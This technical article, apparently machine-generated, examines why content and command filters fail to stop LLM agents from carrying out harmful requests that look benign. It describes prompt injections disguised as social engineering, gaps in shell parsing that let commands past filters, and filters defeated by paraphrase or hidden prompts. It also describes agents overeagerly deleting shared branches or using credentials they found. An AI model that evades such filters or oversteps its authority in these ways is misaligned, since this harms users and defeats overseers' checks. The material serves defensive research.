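# Limits of content and command filters in guarding LLM agents against harmful requests that look benign

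## Agents, filters and harmful requests that look harmless

A large language model (LLM) agent pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, such as a command line or an email client, and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write code, manage files and handle correspondence, and they add filters to stop harmful actions. A content filter classifies text as acceptable or not. A command filter allows or blocks a proposed command by matching it against lists or patterns. Both kinds of filter are better at catching material that somebody has already marked as unsafe than harmful requests that read like ordinary steps in the work.

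Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post that draws on the company's internal incident log, describes one such request. A user asked the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in a software project, and programmers usually keep branches both on their own machines and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. The request was worded ordinarily, and programmers delete branches every day. Any harm came from which branches the command reached and what the user had in mind.

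### One turn of an agent

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes this cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

The harness first builds a long prompt that includes standing instructions, tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, and the user's message. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to act. In the branch case, an early tool call would list the branches. The harness decides whether to allow the call, runs it if so, and appends the output to the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt and proposes its next step, here the deletion. This repeats until the model returns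 a message to the user instead of a tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so the command that does the damage may come long after the user's one-sentence request.

Everything the model reads arrives in the same prompt, including the user's wishes, the harness's rules and the contents of any web page or file. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but relies on the model to follow those labels. Codex also describes to the model a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a command can reach. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

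### Where checks can sit

Microsoft, in the documentation for its agent-building platform Foundry, lists four points at which a developer can scan for risk. Applied to the branch case, they look like this:

| Point in the loop | What a check there reads | What it would find in the branch case |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's message | A request to tidy up |
| Retrieved material | Files, web pages, command output | A list of branch names |
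| Proposed action | The tool and its arguments | A deletion aimed at the shared server |
| Output | The final message to the user | A report that the tidying is done |

When a harmful request looks harmless, a check can detect the harm only in the action the agent proposes, and even then it needs some information about what the user wanted. Foundry's checks on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview and run only if the developer has configured them.

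The four points are a simplification, and Microsoft's newer Agent Control Specification has eight, including separate checks before and after each model call and others when the agent starts and shuts down. OpenAI's developer guide pairs automatic checks on input, output and tools with a pause for approval before side effects such as edits, cancellations or shell commands. The approver, which makes the decision at that pause, can be a person, a set of rules or another model. In Claude Code, the approver is now a model by default on most paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier judges each tool call, and the agent falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

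### Three origins of the harm

A harmful request looks benign when its wording gives no sign of the harm that carrying it out would cause in its real context. Such a request can come from an honest user, a third party who plants text where the agent will read it, or a user who hides their purpose. These sources roughly match model mistakes, prompt injections and harmful tasks, the three risk areas in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early web-browsing agent.

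When the user is honest, the harm is a side effect. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, give the example of a user who wants a restricted account for remote login to a machine. The agent turns on password login for the whole machine, which weakens the security the user was trying to set up. Jones and colleagues reserve the term "unintended behaviour" for cases like this, in which the agent works deliberately towards an outcome the user would reject. They exclude slips, such as an agent clicking Delete when it meant to click Save. Anthropic instead distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, although a filter receives the same command in either case. An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a credential the agent happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect,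 perhaps by assuming a shared resource is private.

Sometimes the danger comes from the agent's surroundings and has little to do with its judgement. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two project folders where the same clean-up command deletes disposable files in one and the source code in the other. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a user asks the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential credentials.

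When a third party plants the instructions, the attack is called a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. Some researchers call this indirect prompt injection and use "direct" for a user's own attempts to get round the rules. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology underlying language models does not distinguish instructions from data, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers on their behalf.

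Early prompt injections were often blunt commands that a filter might recognise. OpenAI reports that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. One example from 2025 was a friendly follow-up about restructuring paperwork, with a request to submit an employee's details for verification. It worked in half of the tests under one particular user prompt. OpenAI considers filtering such text the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also warns that a broad user instruction to review all email and take whatever action is needed makes it easier for planted text to mislead the agent.

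A user can hide a harmful purpose in their own requests, without planting instructions in the material an agent reads. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated, the operators broke their attack into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

These origins are not sharply distinct. A phishing page, which imitates a trusted site to collect passwords, can deceive an agent without giving it any instructions. Anthropic also lists a cause other than the request, a model pursuing its own goal, though the company said it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

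### A different question from chat moderation

Content moderation for chatbots deals with harm that is largely present in the text, such as a threat, so a classifier can often judge whether the text is objectionable by reading it. Moderating an agent requires judging whether an action should happen in a particular context, for a particular user.

Microsoft applies the same content categories to Foundry agents as to plain models: hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, each with a severity threshold. A command that deletes a colleague's branch fits none of these categories. Foundry partly addresses this gap with checks more specific to agents, including detection of injected instructions and a preview feature named Task Adherence.

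In *Contextual Agent Security*, Google researchers Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) give the example of deleting an email, which may be right or wrong depending on what the email contains, whether the user wants to clear out junk or erase sensitive records, and whether the account is personal or belongs to an employer. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. One of them went through all 45 injection tasks in two standard benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and was able to invent a legitimate reason for every one. For example, adding an outsider as owner of a software project is an attack in the benchmark but a routine step when a new technical lead joins.

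The exercise shows that content alone cannot settle these cases, though it may still help. Some of the innocent stories are unlikely. Few people ask an assistant to forward a login security code to an outsider, so a filter that blocked every such request would probably stop more harm than honest work. The value of wording to a filter depends on how often honest users say the same thing, which the exercise does not measure because it imagines only one scenario per task.

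Siu and colleagues propose four conditions for every step an agent takes. The command must come from someone entitled to give it (source authorisation), the overall objective must be permitted (task alignment), the action must serve that objective (action alignment), and information must stay within its proper boundaries (data isolation). *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formalises this view by treating an action *a* at step *t* as secure only with respect to the execution context *C* at that step. Two runs can produce the same action from the same text but differ in *C*, so inspecting the action alone cannot establish that it is secure.

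The conditions help to tell the origins apart. Planted text fails source authorisation because a web page has no authority to give orders. A user with a concealed purpose passes that test but fails task alignment. In the branch case, the user and the task are legitimate, but one action went further than the task allowed. Even when the relevant condition is known, it can be hard to check. The harness can identify who typed the message, but it has no access to a hidden motive and may have no record of which branches a colleague still needs.

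*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports experiments with 2,304 prompts in which models refused unsafe requests in chat yet carried them out through tools. In some settings, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

### Counting errors

Two error rates describe a filter. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 would do harm, and the filter blocks 15 of the harmful calls and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its false-negative rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and its false-positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Despite the low false-positive rate, only 15 of its 64 blocks prevent harm, because harmless calls are so much more common. A stricter setting usually lowers the false-negative rate and raises the false-positive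 rate.

The attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of attempts, or of checked attack effects, in which the attacker achieved their aim. Suppose the 20 harmful calls trace back to an attacker who planted 40 messages. The model ignored 20 of the messages and proposed one harmful call in response to each of the rest. Five calls passed the filter, but two of those failed because a password had expired, and the other three did their damage. The attack success rate is 3 out of 40, or 7.5%. That rate is low in large part because the model ignored half the messages and the password had expired, so it is weak evidence about the filter.

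The rule for counting successful attacks can change the reported rate as much as any defence does. Ding and colleagues run each task three times and count an attack as successful if any run causes harm. If every attempt in the invented case had an independent 7.5% chance of causing harm, that rule would give the same system a rate of 1 − 0.925³, or about 21%. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks for several specific effects in each task, such as a deleted file or a leaked token, and reports the share of all those checks in which the effect occurred. It scores the user's legitimate task separately, to avoid rewarding an agent that is safe only because it gets nothing done.

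Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much such choices can mislead. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, also distort the result. In their worked example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. Rates from different studies are therefore seldom comparable. A comparison within one study is more reliable if the tasks and judge stay the same and only the filter changes.

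### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical result can show that, under its assumptions, no filter of a certain type can separate two cases, however it is trained, but a company can't use that result to work out how often its own agents will meet such cases.

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for example by running the same tasks with and without one protection. Their percentages describe the tasks the researchers chose, and researchers tend to choose tasks on which agents fail. A successful attack still proves that the failure is possible, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues accept testing as an "existence proof" even where they distrust the rates.

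Measurements of products in use reflect ordinary work more closely, but they include few harmful examples. Anthropic's own evaluation used 10,000 real tool calls from its staff but only 52 real overeager actions, so a single misjudged action shifts the false-negative rate by about two percentage points. Those 52 were also cases in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits harm that nobody noticed.

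Incident reports and security disclosures describe failures in real systems and sometimes the events that led to them. They cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur, because a failure becomes public only if someone discovers and publishes it, and the reports rarely record how many similar actions went well or how many a filter stopped.

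## How content filters and command filters reach a decision

Every filter examines part of what is happening, runs a calculation on it and returns a verdict, usually allow or block. The simplest filters compare text with a stored pattern. The most elaborate give a second language model the history of the agent's work and ask it for a judgement. More elaborate filters tend to need more computation, but they can usually take more context into account.

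### Pattern rules over text

A pattern rule describes a set of strings, usually with a regular expression, which can cover many similar phrases in one line. To filter prompt injections, a developer collects phrases that attackers often use, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and writes a pattern for each. The filter scans incoming text for these patterns. Some tools assign each rule a severity and combine the matches before deciding.

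*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes pattern matching as fast and highly precise on known attack vocabulary. Using pattern rules alone, Munirathinam's open-source detector caught about 92% of benchmark attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions and about 99% of those aimed at extracting data. It caught only 35% to 45% of subtler injections that lacked the override words. A pattern rule checks only the wording, so it can miss a paraphrase or translation of an attack it would otherwise catch.

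Other detectors use numerical representations of meaning to compare incoming text with a store of past malicious prompts. This can catch reworded versions of those prompts, but an attack unlike anything in the store still gets through.

### Trained classifiers and their thresholds

A trained classifier learns from examples. People or other models label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under some policy, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the examples don't include a certain harm, the classifier can catch that harm only when the text resembles the unsafe examples.

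Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier of this type for detecting attacks on language models. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the company trained it on a large collection of known attacks, in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It takes only a string of text as input, labels it benign or malicious, and gives a score. In Meta's demonstration, a greeting scores 0.001 and a typical command to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan each separately. The classifier then labels each segment without considering the others.

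The first version of Prompt Guard had an "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label because the objective was "too broad to be useful", according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. Ordinary work emails are full of instructions, so such a label could flag a lot of harmless text.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, needed far more training data. A guard model is a separate model that classifies text or tool calls as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million training samples, some labelled by people and many generated and labelled by other models. To stop the classifier from treating irrelevant words as warning signs, the team wrote matched pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. The word "make" appears in both, so it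 doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. This technique requires the two sentences to differ, but in the branch-deletion case the harmful and harmless requests could be worded identically.

After training, the classifier gives each new text *x* a score *s(x)*, and the filter blocks the text if *s(x)* reaches a threshold *τ*. Some guard models write their verdict as text, but a developer can still extract a score. For *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta says it uses the probability of the first word of the model's answer as the "unsafe" score.

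Suppose three harmless emails score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three harmful ones score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 blocks nothing harmless but misses one harmful email. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three harmful emails but also blocks a harmless one. No threshold gets all six right, because one harmless email scores higher than one of the harmful ones.

The mix of training examples also shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe text. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model became more permissive and reclassified some borderline texts as safe. The team used this effect to train stricter and looser models on different mixes, and labelled texts "controversial" when the models classified them differently. A developer can run Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that treats controversial text as unsafe or a loose mode that treats it as safe. Neither mode is better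 in general. The largest version did better in strict mode on one public benchmark, Aegis, and in loose mode on another, OpenAI's moderation set, because the people who labelled the two benchmarks used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

Qwen3Guard uses nine categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and attempts to override a model's instructions. Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters, has a similar list but receives it as part of its input. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* opens with the task of checking for unsafe content, followed by 14 categories of harm and the conversation. It ends with an instruction to assess only the last message. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the codes of the violated categories.

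Llama Guard 4's template leaves out the agent's reply when checking a user's message, but includes the user's message for context when checking a reply. Only one of the 14 categories, code interpreter abuse, deals directly with running code. Meta's examples of it are attacks that overload a service and attempts to break out of a container or gain extra privileges, so they don't cover deleting a colleague's branch.

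Developers can rewrite the category descriptions to suit their product, although the model wasn't trained on what they add. A poor fit between categories and task can matter more than the threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 at a single setting on two collections. It reports that the model wrongly blocked about a tenth of the harmless items in each, but missed 15% of the violations in one and 46% of the prompt injections in the other.

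gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, has no fixed list at all. It takes a policy written by the developer and the content to classify, reasons through the policy in text, and returns a conclusion. A company can change its rules in the morning and apply them that afternoon without collecting examples or retraining. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms and for subjects too nuanced for a small classifier.

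A model that reads the policy can still misapply it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a deliberately hard internal test that counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right label under all of several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI also found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning helps developers find mistakes, but it may contain invented material, including wording that does not reflect the supplied policy.

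### Judging the history of an interaction

A guard model can also receive a record of the agent's work, including its tool calls and their results. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model trained on 10,939 such cases. The model reads the record together with a policy of numbered rules, writes an analysis, and lists the rules the agent broke. In one demonstration, two cases have the same request, tool call and successful delivery, but the model reaches different verdicts because the policies differ.

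Long policies are hard to apply in practice because a company may have separate rules for privacy, security and legal compliance. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges these rules in an editable tree. The guard first works down the tree to the policy that applies, then classifies the action under it. The whole process takes 240 milliseconds on average. The guard chose the right route in 93.10% of test cases, but when it takes a wrong route, it judges the action under the wrong rules.

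Developers can also prompt a general-purpose model to act as a filter, as Codex does when a second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. Such a reviewer can use the user's own words to judge whether an action goes too far. But it relies on the record the harness provides, which may include web pages and files written by an attacker, so planted text can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

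### Matching commands against lists

Command filters usually begin with lists. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules*, the documentation for a coding agent named CodeBuddy, sets out three ways for a rule to match:

- An exact rule for `npm run build` matches that command and no other.
- A prefix rule for `git` matches any command that starts with that word, including one that merely displays a project's status and one that publishes changes to a shared server.
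- A wildcard rule contains an asterisk that stands for any text, so `npm run *` matches `npm run build`.

A single space can change which commands a wildcard matches. In Claude Code, `ls *` matches `ls` followed by options, while `ls*` also matches `lsof`, a different program. Anthropic documents the distinction, but someone writing a list in a hurry could easily miss it.

Claude Code has allow rules, deny rules and "ask" rules, which require a person's confirmation. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. Anthropic explains that a broad deny rule for a cloud provider's command-line tool blocks every matching call, so a user cannot make an exception by adding a specific allow rule.

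A single line can contain several commands joined by operators, such as "run the tests, and if they pass, publish the result". A filter that checked only the start of the line would approve the second command if it allowed the first. CodeBuddy therefore splits the line and checks each part, and a deny rule applies if any part matches. According to *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026), a practitioner's guide, Codex splits a line only when its structure is simple enough to do so safely.

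Path rules restrict which files and directories an agent may act on. Claude Code's rules can forbid reading or editing certain files, and the program applies them before a tool runs. The University of Vermont warns that these rules and the operating system's sandbox cover different ways of accessing the same file. The sandbox restricts shell commands and every process they start, but it does not restrict Claude Code's built-in file reader.

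### One build command through three filters

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a website from its source files, and the agent proposes `npm run build`. npm manages JavaScript projects, and this command is among the most common in web development. The two lists below each contain one rule from Anthropic's sample configuration. The guard model uses Llama Guard 4's template and would likely give the verdict shown, since nothing in the exchange fits a category of harm.

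| Filter | What it reads | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix allowlist containing `npm run *` | The command | Whether the command begins with `npm run` | Match, so it allows the command |
| Denylist containing `git push *` | The command | Whether the command begins with `git push` | No match, so it has no reason to block |
| Guard model | 14 harm categories, the user's request and the agent's message with the command | A judgement on the last message | "Safe" |

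All three are right, but none has examined what the build will do. When npm receives the word "build", it runs whatever instructions a project file lists under that name. Those instructions may compile a website, delete a folder or upload data. Checking a command against the lists doesn't involve opening that file. The file's contents would reach the guard model only if the agent had read the file earlier and the developer had included that part of the history.

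The denylist is also weaker because it allows any command its author did not think of, whereas the allowlist blocks unlisted commands by default. However, the allowlist also blocks harmless commands that nobody has listed yet.

### What happens between the check and the run

A command filter checks a command before it reaches the shell, the program that carries it out. Before running the command, the shell replaces variable names with their values, turns wildcards into lists of files, and may run another command to produce part of the text. A rule that matches the original text can therefore approve something different from what runs.

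A filter can imitate some of the shell's processing, but it then needs its own parser for the shell's grammar, and any difference between the two parsers may let a harmful command through. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a vulnerability disclosed in 2025, in which parsing gaps let commands past Claude Code's check for read-only operations. Exploiting it reliably required untrusted content in the agent's context.

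Even with better parsing, a filter cannot always determine what a command will do. A file path may be a link to another file, and the link's target can change after the filter has checked it. A variable's value may depend on a step that hasn't run yet.

General-purpose interpreters cause a larger problem. An interpreter such as Python runs any program it receives, including one that reads files, deletes them or contacts other machines. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` therefore permits nearly anything that the user's account can do. Adding the usual deletion command to a denylist doesn't help, because a Python program can delete files without calling it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers to allow precise prefixes, such as the command for running a project's tests, and to avoid broad ones for interpreters or download tools.

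Even a precise command rule doesn't fully determine what code runs. An agent allowed to run the tests can run whatever the test files contain at that moment, and it may have just edited them. The rule is still much narrower than permission to run Python, because it confines the agent to one known entry point and leaves a clear record in the project's files. But it limits only which command the agent can start, so a sandbox is needed to limit what the resulting processes can reach.

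The guard in *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies rules verified with the proof-checking system Lean. It stops calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, including general shell commands, so a coding agent could do little under it. These calls made up 13% of the calls it stopped in one of its two benchmarks.

The approach works better for tools with fixed fields. In simulated customer-service work, LeanGuard can check whether a customer owns a record and has confirmed a change. It stopped 338 unconfirmed changes and 268 actions on resources that belonged to somebody else. These checks work because the system records ownership and confirmation, while a shell command has no field for either.

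### A command checker that escalates unclear cases

CARE, which Liu and colleagues built, combines many of these methods and calls a language model only when its rules give an unclear result. It receives one shell command at a time, along with limited information about the machine, such as the agent's working folder and where links lead. It does not receive the user's request, the conversation or the agent's reasoning.

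CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers and some simple disguises without running anything. It then parses the result into a tree that shows which programs the command calls, with which arguments, and how its parts connect. If parsing fails and the command contains high-risk terms, CARE blocks it.

Four analyses then each produce a number between 0 and 1:

- The semantic score reflects what type of operation the command performs. Reading a file scores low and gaining extra privileges scores high, with additions for risky options or targets.
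- The path score combines the location with the kind of access. Reading a system file is usually harmless, so it scores much lower than writing to one, but any access to a file that holds secrets scores high.
- The pattern score comes from a bank of 139 rules, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques.
- The structure score rises when the command hands execution to another program or nests its parts in suspicious ways.

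CARE adds these numbers with fixed weights:

score = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, blocks one that scores 0.35 or more, and treats anything between as a warning. It blocks some commands in the warning range at once, such as those that write to a protected location. It sends the rest, along with the evidence, to a language model instructed to refuse when in doubt. In one worked example, a command meant to keep an intruder's code active scored 0.6 on the semantic analysis and zero on the other analyses. Its total score was 0.18, so CARE sent it to the model, which blocked it.

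Liu and colleagues tested different values of the lower threshold on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. For this test, they left out the language model and counted every warning as a block.

| Lower threshold | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.8% | 23.1% |
| 0.15 | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.20 | 65.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.30 | 35.9% | 1.5% |

The chosen setting for the command filter is 0.15. Lowering it to 0.10 catches another fifth of the dangerous commands but blocks almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Raising it greatly reduces protection and lets through hardly any more harmless commands.

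Adding the language model halved the false-positive rate to 0.9% without changing the share of dangerous commands caught. The guard now allowed three harmless commands that the rules alone had blocked, all of which copied files between machines. But the model can also let dangerous commands through. Of 600 commands that another copy of the same model had written in response to malicious prompts, 37% passed the guard and ran successfully under the rules alone, compared with 52.5% when the model was added. Without any guard, 75% ran successfully. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model was too lenient partly because it was judging wording like its own.

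They also apply the error rates to a case where 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, the full system would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 90 harmless ones.

CARE's designers say it partly reduces risk. It cannot detect when several commands, each harmless alone, are dangerous together. It also could not settle the branch-deletion case, because it never receives the user's request.

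### Speed, cost and known patterns

The most obvious advantage of the simpler filters is speed. In Liu and colleagues' main test, a set of 22 pattern rules took about a hundredth of a millisecond per command, and CARE's rules took about a third of a millisecond. A general model prompted as a judge took 46 milliseconds, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model took 460. Over a turn with 300 tool calls, the safeguard model adds more than two minutes of waiting, while CARE's rules add a tenth of a second. The rules also need no graphics processor.

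Fixed rules are also predictable, since the same command under the same rules always gets the same verdict, and a developer can find out which rule produced it. Codex lets developers attach examples to a rule of commands that should and shouldn't match, and reports an error at startup if any example gives the wrong result. Language-model judges are less predictable because their verdicts can change with the model or the phrasing of the prompt.

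Simple pattern matching can beat much more elaborate methods on familiar attacks. The 22 pattern rules caught only 17% of the dangerous commands in the main test, though they blocked no harmless ones. On a separate collection drawn from a public archive of exploits, they had the best overall score of all the guards tested, including those that used language models. Published exploit code tends to repeat the same destructive phrases, which rules can match without any context.

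These strengths are why companies often put a lightweight filter first. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and passes only the relevant material to a slower reasoning model. The company sets the first stage to flag even borderline content, because the second stage can correct false alarms but never receives what the first misses.

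## Theoretical limits on what a filter can tell apart

Some of a filter's mistakes come from poor rules or too few training examples, and better engineering can remove them. Others would remain in any filter that received the same text or had the same amount of time to analyse it. Researchers can identify such cases with mathematical arguments.

### When both cases give the filter the same text

In *Shall We Approve?*, a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, in two project folders. `make` follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile, and `clean` names one set of them. In one project, `clean` deletes only the `build` folder, which the second `make` recreates. In the other, it deletes the source code and the project's history.

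The request and the command are the same in both projects, so a filter that receives only those two texts must treat the projects alike. It can always allow the command, always block it or choose at random, but it blocks the harmful command with the same probability *b* as the harmless one. If a share *p* of such cases is harmful, the filter's expected error is:

error = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

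Suppose a fraction *p* of the commands with a given text are harmful, and a filter that sees only the text blocks them with probability *b*. Its expected error rate is *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, where the first term counts harmful commands that it allows and the second counts harmless commands that it blocks. This formula is linear in *b*, so the error is lowest either when the filter always allows the command, which gives an error of *p*, or when it always blocks it, which gives 1 − *p*. No filter restricted to this text can have an error below min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

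Suppose that 3 out of 100 projects have a destructive Makefile. A filter that allows everything makes 3 errors, one that blocks everything makes 97, and one that decides by coin toss makes 50 on average. The filter that allows everything is right 97% of the time but prevents no harm. If losing the source code is 100 times as bad as a needless block, blocking everything does less total harm (97 units against 300), but then nobody can use the agent to clean a project.

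Harmful and harmless inputs often overlap without being identical. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups of inputs by their total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if every input is equally likely in both groups and 1 if the groups have no inputs in common. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses it to limit a monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases it blocks and the share of harmless cases it allows:

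balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

If 40% of destructive clean-up commands contain an option that harmless ones never contain, and the rest look exactly like harmless ones, the total variation distance is 0.4 and balanced accuracy cannot exceed 70%. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) gives a related limit on the share of harmful cases caught, which is at most the false-positive rate plus the total variation distance. In the same example, a filter that blocks 5% of harmless commands can catch at most 45% of destructive ones.

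*What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no rule or combination of rules can beat the best trade-off between missed harm and false blocks that the available information permits. Three guard models reading the same command may come closer to that limit than one, but they cannot exceed it. The proof covers a single decision, in which the filter has no influence on what the agent proposes. Over a long task, a refusal can change what the agent proposes next. For example, the agent may open the Makefile, find the problem and choose a safer command. A filter's results over a whole task can therefore be better or worse than its single-decision error rates suggest.

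Sometimes the deciding fact is available, but the filter runs too early to receive it. For *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of agent tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line of company policy or the status of a ticket, which determines whether an action is authorised. The two tasks are identical until a tool returns that fact. Monitors predicting a violation before then scored between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. A check at that stage would have to look up the fact itself.

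The strongest objection to the identical-input argument is that a developer can usually give the filter more information. A filter that also reads the Makefile receives different text for the two projects, so the bound of min(*p*, 1 − *p*) no longer applies. In the paired tasks of *Shall We Approve?*, an approver with a record of what each command did in a trial run could tell most harmful commands from their harmless counterparts.

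Filters can also fail when the text contains the information they need. Xu simulated a service in which an assistant states a customer's personal details and sometimes gives a value belonging to another customer. When the wrong value was as plausible as the right one, nine language models scored at chance, as the bound requires. When the wrong value was an obvious mismatch, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% but the models averaged 60.9%. In a comparison of instructions, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A guard model's poor score therefore does not prove that the text lacked the answer.

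### When the filter has less time than the model

Two prompts can differ in a way that takes too long to detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a theorem about this problem using ideas from cryptography. The theorem involves four programs:

- An innocent prompt generator quickly writes prompts that do not lead to harmful output. Its prompts must be varied enough that nobody could simply list them.
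- A malicious prompt generator takes about as long to run.
- A specially constructed language model is an altered version of an ordinary one.
- A filter reads each prompt before the model does. It has no access to the model's internal workings in use and runs much faster than the model.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a long, predictable time that using many computers at once cannot shorten much. One proposal from 1996 requires squaring a number repeatedly, with a shortcut that only the puzzle's maker can use. Decades of experience suggest that nobody else can speed up the calculation substantially, though this has not been proved.

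Under that assumption, for every suitable generator of innocent prompts, there exist a generator of malicious prompts and a constructed model that responds to them with harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the malicious prompts from the innocent ones with more than a small advantage over guessing. Such a filter can block every prompt, but if it accepts nearly all innocent prompts, it must also accept nearly all malicious ones.

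The proof relies on the random choices a language model makes when it writes text. Encrypted data looks random to anyone who cannot decrypt it, so a prompt can hide a request in choices that appear ordinary. The constructed model has enough time to solve the puzzle that protects the request, but the filter does not. This is a computational version of the identical-input problem, since prompts with hidden requests look almost the same as ordinary ones to a fast filter, though a filter with unlimited time could find the difference.

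The theorem proves only that some model can defeat every fast filter. An ordinary commercial model has no built-in procedure for solving such puzzles and following the instructions hidden in them, so the proof does not provide a working attack on one. Ball and colleagues concede that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also does not establish how often people send such prompts, and it is equally consistent with a filter that misses 2% of ordinary attacks and one that misses 40%.

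Ball and colleagues respond that weaknesses once thought artificial have caused real losses. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. Such cases are a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will stop everything, but they can't be used to estimate the risk for any particular product.

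Another objection is that a filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues answer that a developer with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe. This answer is less convincing for agents, where a company may reasonably pay for a second capable model that only reviews actions. Ball and colleagues' stronger theorems allow the filter much more time, up to any polynomial amount, the usual standard for practical computation in cryptography. However, these theorems require a model that cooperates with malicious users through secret or public keys, so they are much more relevant to a model that somebody has deliberately tampered with than to an honest model that makes mistakes.

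Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's output. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the proof constructs both the model and the standard of harm, and the filter cannot consult that standard. The result is most relevant where the consequences of an output are hard to judge, as in a cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

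### When the harm depends on what a program will do

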